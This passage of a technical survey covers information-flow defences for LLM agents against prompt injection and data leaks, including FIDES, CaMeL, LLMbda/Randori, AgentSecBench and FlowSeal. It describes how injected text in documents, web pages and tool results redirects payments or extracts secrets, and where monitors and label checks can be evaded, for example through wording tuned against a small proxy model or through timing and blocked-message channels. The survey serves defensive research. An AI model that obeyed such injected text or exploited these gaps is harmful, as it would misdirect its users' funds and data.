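*GIF* claims in its abstract to achieve near-perfect recall, catching nearly every violation, without the help of a second model. But the method's average AUROC on AgentDAM is 0.75, so any cut-off that caught 99% of violations would also flag at least 24% of harmless runs. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks, the minimum would be 7% to 8%, and the actual rates could be much higher.

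A score alone cannot distinguish harmful influence from ordinary use of a document, so Štorek and colleagues also gave the most influential spans to a language model that decides whether to allow each action. With three spans per action, the small model Qwen 3 8B did about as well on the two prompt-injection benchmarks as GPT-5.5 did with the entire run, at less than an eightieth of the cost. GIF is therefore useful for choosing evidence for a reviewer, but the final decision again comes from a model that reads the attacker's text.

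Like RTBAS's attention classifier, GIF needs a model's internal calculations, so the researchers tested whether a small open model could stand in for a larger one. They used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and by GPT-OSS 120B, which is 200 times its size. No measure of detection differed by more than 0.9 percentage points from an analysis by the original model.

The theorem doesn't transfer in the same way, because the small model's score bounds how much small changes affect its own next token, not the large model's. An attacker could look for wording that affects the large model but not the small one, and the benchmark doesn't include attacks designed to do this.

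*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, another way to trace influence. The tool examines a finished run for content that an agent has copied, rewritten or summarised, and for inputs that affected a decision without appearing in the output. On an accompanying benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. That comparison probably favours NeuroTaint, because FIDES labels cautiously by design and F1 penalises false alarms. Because the audit happens after the run, it cannot stop an email from being sent, but it can help a developer find the source of a leak.

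### Testing with paired histories

Influence scores are indirect evidence of what the agent would do if the hidden text were different. A tester can measure this directly by running the agent on pairs of histories that differ only in that text. A confidentiality test for the bookkeeping assistant might go as follows.

1. Choose the observer and the hidden text, here the supplier and the ledger record.
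2. Write two histories that are identical except that the record shows invoice 417 as paid in one and open in the other.
3. Run the agent many times on each, in random order and with its memory reset before every run.
4. Record everything the supplier could notice, including how long an email took and whether one arrived at all.
5. Use half of the runs to find a rule that guesses which ledger the agent had, and check the rule on the other half.

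If the rule guesses correctly more often than chance can explain, the system leaks. If it doesn't, a better rule might still succeed. The experiments with secret numbers showed that a trained model may find leaks in replies that look harmless.

Step 4 matters especially for systems that choose labels. A tester who compared only the emails that arrived would miss the leak in the λ = 0.1 example, where the supplier learns from not receiving an email. Comparing two sets of runs on the same history also helps. If the rule seems to distinguish them, something other than the history has changed, such as the load on the server.

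In a test of integrity, the two histories differ only in the supplier's web page, and the tester compares the payments.

The number of runs limits what such a test can establish. Suppose a tester draws 629 attacks at random from some population, runs each independently, and sees none succeed. If the true success rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)⁶²⁹. Setting that probability to 5% gives r = 0.475%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate in that population is below about 0.5%. At a rate of 0.475%, an attacker who could try a thousand times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

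This calculation does not apply to RTBAS's 629 AgentDojo cases because they were not sampled independently from the attacks it might face. Even a random sample provides no evidence about attacks outside the population it was drawn from, and an attacker who knows the defence will look for those.

Comparing two small rates takes even more runs. Suppose the assistant's emails contain a certain phrase 1% of the time with one ledger and 2% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs with each ledger is about

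n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

To tell 1% from 1.1%, the tester would need about 163,000 runs with each. Noninterference requires the two rates to be exactly equal, which no number of runs can show.

### AgentSecBench

Alpay and Alpay's benchmark, AgentSecBench, has three tests. In the first, a document ends with an instruction to output a marker. In the second, the context includes a secret passphrase that belongs to another customer. In the third, a tool's result contains an instruction to use a forbidden tool. Each test has eight cases, and each case is paired with a harmless run that leaves out the marker. Subtracting the rate at which markers appear in the output of the harmless runs corrects for markers that the model produces by chance.

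The researchers ran all the cases with six defences on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, 576 runs in total. They also recorded whether each defence had removed the marker before the model read the text. The table converts their rates into counts. Each of the three attack columns covers 16 attacked runs, and the last column covers all 48.

| Defence | Obeyed the document | Revealed the passphrase | Chose the forbidden tool | Marker removed first |
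|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Remove other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Remove forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The marker never appeared in the output of the 288 harmless runs, or of the 106 attacked runs where a defence had removed it first. All 60 successful attacks happened while the marker was still in the model's input. This strongly supports removal as a defence against exact copying, but the result is expected because a model is very unlikely to invent the same marker.

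With delimiters, the models revealed the passphrase in nine runs, compared with three without them. The delimiters may have drawn attention to the text, but 16 runs are too few to be confident that they made the leak worse. The models ignored the document's instruction even when they had no defence, so a zero in the first column is not evidence that a defence works.

Eight pairs are too few to measure the difference between attacked and harmless runs precisely. Alpay and Alpay give an inequality for the error: if the n pairs are independent, the measured difference is off from the true one by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−nε²/2). For n = 8 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.96, while the largest possible difference is 1. A margin of 0.05 would require almost 3,000 pairs. Repeating the same eight would not help, because the models always output the most likely next token and would have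 given the same answers again.

The benchmark's formula for risk also applies to influence-based labelling. Let q be the chance that the forbidden text remains in the model's input, p_open the chance of a violation when it does, and p_closed the chance when it does not. Then

risk = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed.

Redaction lowers q, but influence-based labelling leaves it at 1, so the risk that the model writes something forbidden is p_open. The label can still stop the output afterwards, and if the influence estimate misses a fraction r of the violations, the remaining risk is r × p_open. For example, if an attack makes the assistant propose a bad payment in 10% of runs and the estimate misses 6.5% of those payments, 0.65% of the attacks succeed. Both rates depend on the attack, and an attacker can search for wording that raises both.

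## Noninterference theorems for whole agents

Redaction and influence-based labelling both start from a history that already mixes restricted text with other text. An agent can instead keep restricted text out of its main history, so that nothing needs to be removed later. With this design, researchers have proved properties of an agent's entire run, not just of one model call.

### A planner that does not read the results

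In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a planning model calls the tools, and only a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text. Ordinary code passes data between them. When the bookkeeping assistant fetches the supplier's web page, the code stores the text under a name such as PAGE and shows the planner only that name. The planner can ask the quarantined model to find the account number in PAGE and gets back another name, ACCOUNT, which it can use in a payment. The code fills in the real number just before the call runs.

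Hiding a page from the planner protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. An instruction on the page can't make the assistant change a password. But an attacker can put a false account number on the page, and if the planner has already decided to make a payment, the money will go to that account.

Garby and colleagues show both effects with an example adapted from CaMeL. A user asks an agent to send a reminder about a meeting, but the email that mentions the meeting ends with a request for a cancellation. An agent that kept everything in one conversation sent the cancellation. A second agent wrote its program before reading any email and sent the reminder. However, the stored values also need labels, because the quarantined model had taken the recipient's address from the email and an attacker could have redirected the message.

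### Hiding and expanding variables in FIDES

FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), combines the two ideas. It labels the planner's context and handles each tool call in five steps.

1. The tool returns a result in which each field can have its own label.
2. The program compares each field's label with the context's label. It leaves the field visible if its label flows to the context's. Otherwise, it stores the field in memory, with its label, and shows a variable name instead.
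3. The planner reads the result and writes the next tool call, using variable names where it needs hidden values.
4. The program expands the names, replacing each with the stored value and its label.
5. The program checks the call against the policy, and runs it only if it passes.

The hidden fields never enter the context, so the context's label does not rise. Unlike RTBAS's placeholder, a variable name lets the planner pass the hidden value to a tool without reading it. The call and its arguments have separate labels, so a policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.

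Some tasks depend on what a variable contains. For example, to pay invoice 417 only if it is open, the planner needs the invoice's status in its context. It can call a tool named `inspect`, which adds the hidden text to the context and raises the context's label. To reveal less, the planner can first have the quarantined model reduce the text to a yes or no, then inspect only that answer. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can reject untrusted free text but accept an untrusted yes or no, which gives an attacker little room for an instruction.

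Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, not counting cases that the researchers considered harmless or that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Suite | Basic agent, checks off | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
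|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Hiding results made GPT-4o less capable, partly because it confused variable names. With the checks on, it still completed more tasks than the basic agent, except in the travel suite, where the policy lets many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

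These tests hid fields only when they were untrusted, not when they were private, and did not use the restricted yes-or-no answers, so they provide no evidence about how well either feature works.

### Explicit secrecy

The confidentiality property that Costa and colleagues claim for this design is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one path through the agent's run, meaning a particular sequence of steps. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. The path satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ with the same public part,

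g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public part.

The definition compares different data along the same path. It does not ask whether private data determined which path the agent took.

Suppose the assistant inspects the ledger and sends the supplier a standard thank-you message only if the company has paid. Both the message and the address come from public variables. On the path where the assistant sends the message, the supplier receives the same text whatever the ledger contains, and on the other path it receives nothing. Each path satisfies explicit secrecy, yet the supplier can tell whether the company has paid by whether the message arrives.

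Costa and colleagues accept this leak deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from calling any tool with public effects once it has called one that may read private data. They point out that web browsers and the Android monitoring system TaintDroid make the same compromise.

As printed, the definition also seems to miss some direct leaks. It fixes the arguments of each call along the path, including any text the model copied from an earlier result. Under a literal reading, a run that looked up the ledger and emailed its contents would pass, because g would produce the same email for every ledger. FIDES would block that email when it checked the argument's label, so the system is stricter here than the formal property.

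The definition also treats the model as a deterministic function and leaves out timing. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop, but describe FIDES's confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy.

### What CaMeL enforces

CaMeL's planning model writes a whole program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with the sources that influenced it and the people who may read it. Before a sensitive tool call, it checks these tags against a policy. A program is more flexible than a fixed loop because it can contain its own branches and loops.

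The check is reliable only if the tags are correct. Skipped branches and an untracked retry loop can make them wrong, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a string literal. CaMeL has no proof that would rule out such errors, because Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed it, left formalisation to future work.

### Conversations with labels

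Garby and colleagues built the language LLMbda to provide such a proof. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, with commands for talking to a model. Each value has a label, and so does the conversation.

| Command | What it does | The conversation's label |
|---|---|---|
| `send` | Adds a prompt | Rises to cover the prompt |
| `recv` | Samples the model's reply, adds it and runs it as code | Applies to everything the code computes |
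| `fork` | Runs part of the program on a temporary copy | Returns to what it was before |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation | Falls to the label of the decision to clear it |

With these commands, a programmer can write the quarantined model in a few lines. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the untrusted text and returns the reply. The reply carries an untrusted label, while the main conversation keeps its own. Programmers can therefore use the dual-LLM pattern where they need it instead of making it a fixed part of the system.

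A programmer could write a redactor the same way, by clearing a copy of the conversation and sending back only the permitted messages. But if a screener had read the whole history, the language would not let it lower the new conversation's label unless the programmer explicitly relabelled the screener's choice.

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule applies differently to `send` depending on whether the text is private or the decision to send it is. A program may add the private ledger record to a public conversation, and the conversation then becomes private regardless of what the record contains. But the program may not add anything to a public conversation, even a harmless word, in a step that runs only because the ledger shows the invoice as paid.

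Code in the model's reply runs under the conversation's label. If the model has read the supplier's page, everything that code computes is untrusted, whatever the attacker persuaded the model to write.

### Noninterference when a run may not finish

Because the interpreter can stop a run, the probabilities of the finished outcomes may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the run doesn't finish, either because the interpreter blocks it or because the program runs forever. Garby and colleagues had to decide how two such incomplete distributions may differ.

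Suppose the model uses public text to draft a reply to the supplier. It writes "Thanks" in 60% of runs and "Please resend" in 40%. If the draft is "Please resend", the program checks the ledger and, if the company has paid, tries to add a note to the public conversation. The interpreter blocks the note, and the run stops.

| Outcome | Invoice open (μ) | Invoice paid (ν) | Common upper bound (ω) |
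|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Please resend" | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Run stops | 0% | 40% | 0% |

When the invoice is open, every run finishes. When it is paid, 40% of runs stop. The two distributions are compatible if some third distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q that the observer can distinguish.

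Two distributions are compatible if making runs finish more often could turn both into the same distribution. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) requires this compatibility whenever two starting points look alike to the observer. Garby and colleagues prove that every program in the language satisfies TIPNI.

The definition still rules out ordinary leaks. Suppose every run finished, and the model wrote "Thanks" in 60% of runs when the invoice was open and 80% when it was paid, and "Please resend" in the rest. A common upper bound would need at least 80% for "Thanks" and 40% for "Please resend". That adds up to 120%, so no such distribution exists.

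The researchers first tried a definition that compares only finished runs, but it was wrong. In the example, "Thanks" makes up 60% of finished runs when the invoice is open and 100% when it is paid. The definition would therefore reject the program, even though the ledger affects only whether a run finishes.

For programs that always finish, TIPNI requires the two distributions to be equal, as ordinary probabilistic noninterference does. For other programs, it limits the difference. Write div(μ) for the probability that a run does not finish. Then

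½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)).

This follows from the common upper bound ω. For each outcome, the difference between μ and ν is at most the gap between ω and μ plus the gap between ω and ν. Because ω sums to at most 1, the gaps between ω and μ total at most div(μ), and those between ω and ν total at most div(ν).

In the example, both sides are half of 40%, or 20%, so the leak is as large as the theorem allows. If the interpreter blocked one run in a thousand when the invoice was paid and none when it was open, the limit would be 0.05%.

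The left side includes only finished runs, but a supplier may also notice that no email arrived. Counting a missing email as an outcome raises the difference in the example to 40%, which lets the supplier guess the invoice's status correctly 70% of the time if both cases are equally likely beforehand. In general, this larger difference is still at most the greater of div(μ) and div(ν). Both bounds apply to a single run, so an outside loop that restarts blocked runs can leak more.

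### The proof by skipping

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way to run programs. It skips a computation as soon as the computation's label becomes one that a chosen observer may not see, and substitutes an empty value with the same label. They then prove three facts.

1. Skipping never makes an outcome less likely for the observer. The skipped part could not have changed anything the observer sees, except by preventing the run from finishing.
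2. Two starting points that look alike give exactly the same distribution when the program skips, because it never uses the data in which they differ.
3. The probabilities in this distribution add up to at most 1.

The skipping distribution is therefore the common upper bound ω. In the example, skipping the ledger check lets every run finish, which gives 60% "Thanks" and 40% "Please resend" for both ledgers.

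Earlier proofs for simple languages removed the restricted code before running the program. Garby and colleagues can't do this because the model may write new code during the run, so in their proof, what to skip is determined as the program runs. Their skipping version has 76 rules, and they checked the whole proof in Lean.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem represents the model as a function that takes the text of a conversation and gives a probability to each possible reply. Like the single-call argument, the proof works for any such function, so it doesn't depend on how a neural network works. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but whatever it produces after reading the instruction cannot affect a result labelled trusted, unless the program endorses that output or the run fails to finish.

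The interpreter is itself a Lean program, and in a second theorem Garby and colleagues prove that its results follow the distribution used in the security theorem. To their knowledge, this is the first program calling a language model to be itself the subject of machine-checked security theorems. The proof does not cover the web request that fetches each reply or the Python code that connects the interpreter to AgentDojo.

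The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **Replies depend only on the recorded conversation.** The proof treats each reply as a fresh, independent sample. A provider that kept a memory between calls, or reused cache entries computed from deleted text, would break this assumption.
- **The labels are right.** As in RTBAS, a value without a label counts as trusted and public.
- **Nobody measures time.** The mathematical model has no clock, so a private computation that delays a public reply does not count as a leak.
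- **Tools are part of the program.** In the benchmark, a payment changes a record that the program returns at the end. A real email tool would send messages during the run, and a supplier could read one even if the run later stopped. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their language needs a better model of outside tools.

### Endorsement and declassification

Many useful tasks require an exception. If the user asks the assistant to pay the account listed on the supplier's page, the payment has to use untrusted text. The command `endorse` relabels a value as trusted and leaves its confidentiality label unchanged. It cannot make the result more trusted than the decision to run the command, so code that runs because of untrusted text cannot use it to produce a trusted value.

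Endorsing a value removes its integrity guarantee, but Garby and colleagues prove that confidentiality is preserved: TIPNI still holds for an observer who sees only public data, whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. Endorsing the account number could let an attacker redirect the payment, but it could not leak the ledger's contents into a public email.

The same proof covers declassification if the two parts of the label swap roles. A program could then release the fact that the company has paid, and the supplier's page would still not influence results labelled trusted. The theorem protects only one part at a time, so it would guarantee nothing if a program could relabel both parts freely.

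An attacker might also influence what gets released by steering the model into including the price limit in a summary that the program then declassifies. One of FIDES's policies addresses this by allowing a call only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. Costa and colleagues note that if a developer enforces this policy without the confidentiality check, private data can leave only through trusted decisions, which they assume are intentional.

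A programmer can limit an exception by endorsing only a choice from a fixed list, such as the email categories. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so eight categories allow up to 3 bits per email, or 60 bits over 20 emails. The program must check that the model's answer is on the list before endorsing it, because the model might return any text. FIDES's typed answers rely on the same reasoning, but Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a run whether an admitted value was an intended exception or a leak.

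### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planning model put `endorse` commands in the code it writes. The model writes this code before it sees any outside data, so an attacker can't add endorsements, but the model itself can still endorse too much.

The researchers tested Randori and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks per task and three repetitions. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would not include, so it fails even without label checks. The last column covers the other 47 combinations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

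| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% ± 18.9 | 65% ± 6.7 | 139 of 141 (90% to 99.8%) |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% ± 20.0 | 63.4% ± 6.8 | 141 of 141 (92.4% to 100%) |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% ± 6.2 | 141 of 141 (92.4% to 100%) |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 60.2% ± 7.2 | 141 of 141 (92.4% to 100%) |
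| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 56.2% ± 6.8 | 141 of 141 (92.4% to 100%) |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 | 141 of 141 (92.4% to 100%) |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% ± 7.4 | 138 of 141 (88.9% to 99.6%) |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30% ± 8.1 | 134 of 134 (92.4% to 100%) |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% ± 7.9 | 141 of 141 (92.4% to 100%) |

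Randori's two failures in 1,296 attacked runs came from the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The planner endorsed the file's contents because the task required it, so the attacker's request reached the payment tool. Without endorsement, the interpreter blocks both this attack and the genuine payment.

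CaMeL resisted nearly every attack even with its checks off, because its planner writes the program before reading any outside text. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of that separation more than the effect of either system's labels. With its checks off, CaMeL did fail in two runs where the attack should have needed a missing tool, because the user had asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely and the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool named in them.

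Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, but with only 16 distinct tasks, the two systems' intervals overlap. Under attack, the intervals do not overlap, but the table excludes the many CaMeL runs that did not finish.

The two agents also enforced different policies, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that Randori's are looser than CaMeL's. According to the list they publish, Randori requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount for an immediate payment, and a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient for a scheduled one. Under these rules, the bookkeeping assistant could schedule a payment to the attacker's account without any endorsement. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees that the labels are accurate, not that the developer checks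 the right ones. Some of Randori's advantage may therefore come from its looser policies.

### Later designs

*Language-Based Agent Control* presents TypeGuard, which checks generated code before it runs. The model writes Haskell, and the compiler rejects code that does not fit the types in the developer's own program. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard resisted all 105 attack cases in AgentDojo's Slack suite. With policies on, it completed 8 of 21 tasks, compared with 15 without them and 7 for CaMeL under the same conditions. Garby and colleagues suggest asking the user about tasks the policies block. Randori's planner can endorse the data instead.

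Odersky and colleagues take a similar approach with tacit, which uses the type system of Scala 3 to stop generated code from sending classified data over the network. The system resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials. Both systems let the model write new code after reading untrusted text, so their security depends on the type checks and not on a separate planner. Neither has a machine-checked theorem about the complete agent.

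FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, defends against people who trick an agent into disclosing private records. Its threat model excludes prompt injection. Code outside the agent's model allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to known bad ones. For other recipients, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

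FlowSeal's theorem states that content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this second model wrongly answers "SAFE". Its guarantee therefore depends on a model's judgement, unlike LLMbda's. In tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage through selective deletion fell from 34.7% under an earlier defence to zero under FlowSeal.

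The paper claims that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to a language model, but Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code that checks each call before it runs. FlowSeal relies on a model for enforcement more than FIDES does. FlowSeal's theorem covers only the content of messages that are sent, not what someone could learn from the fact that a message was blocked.
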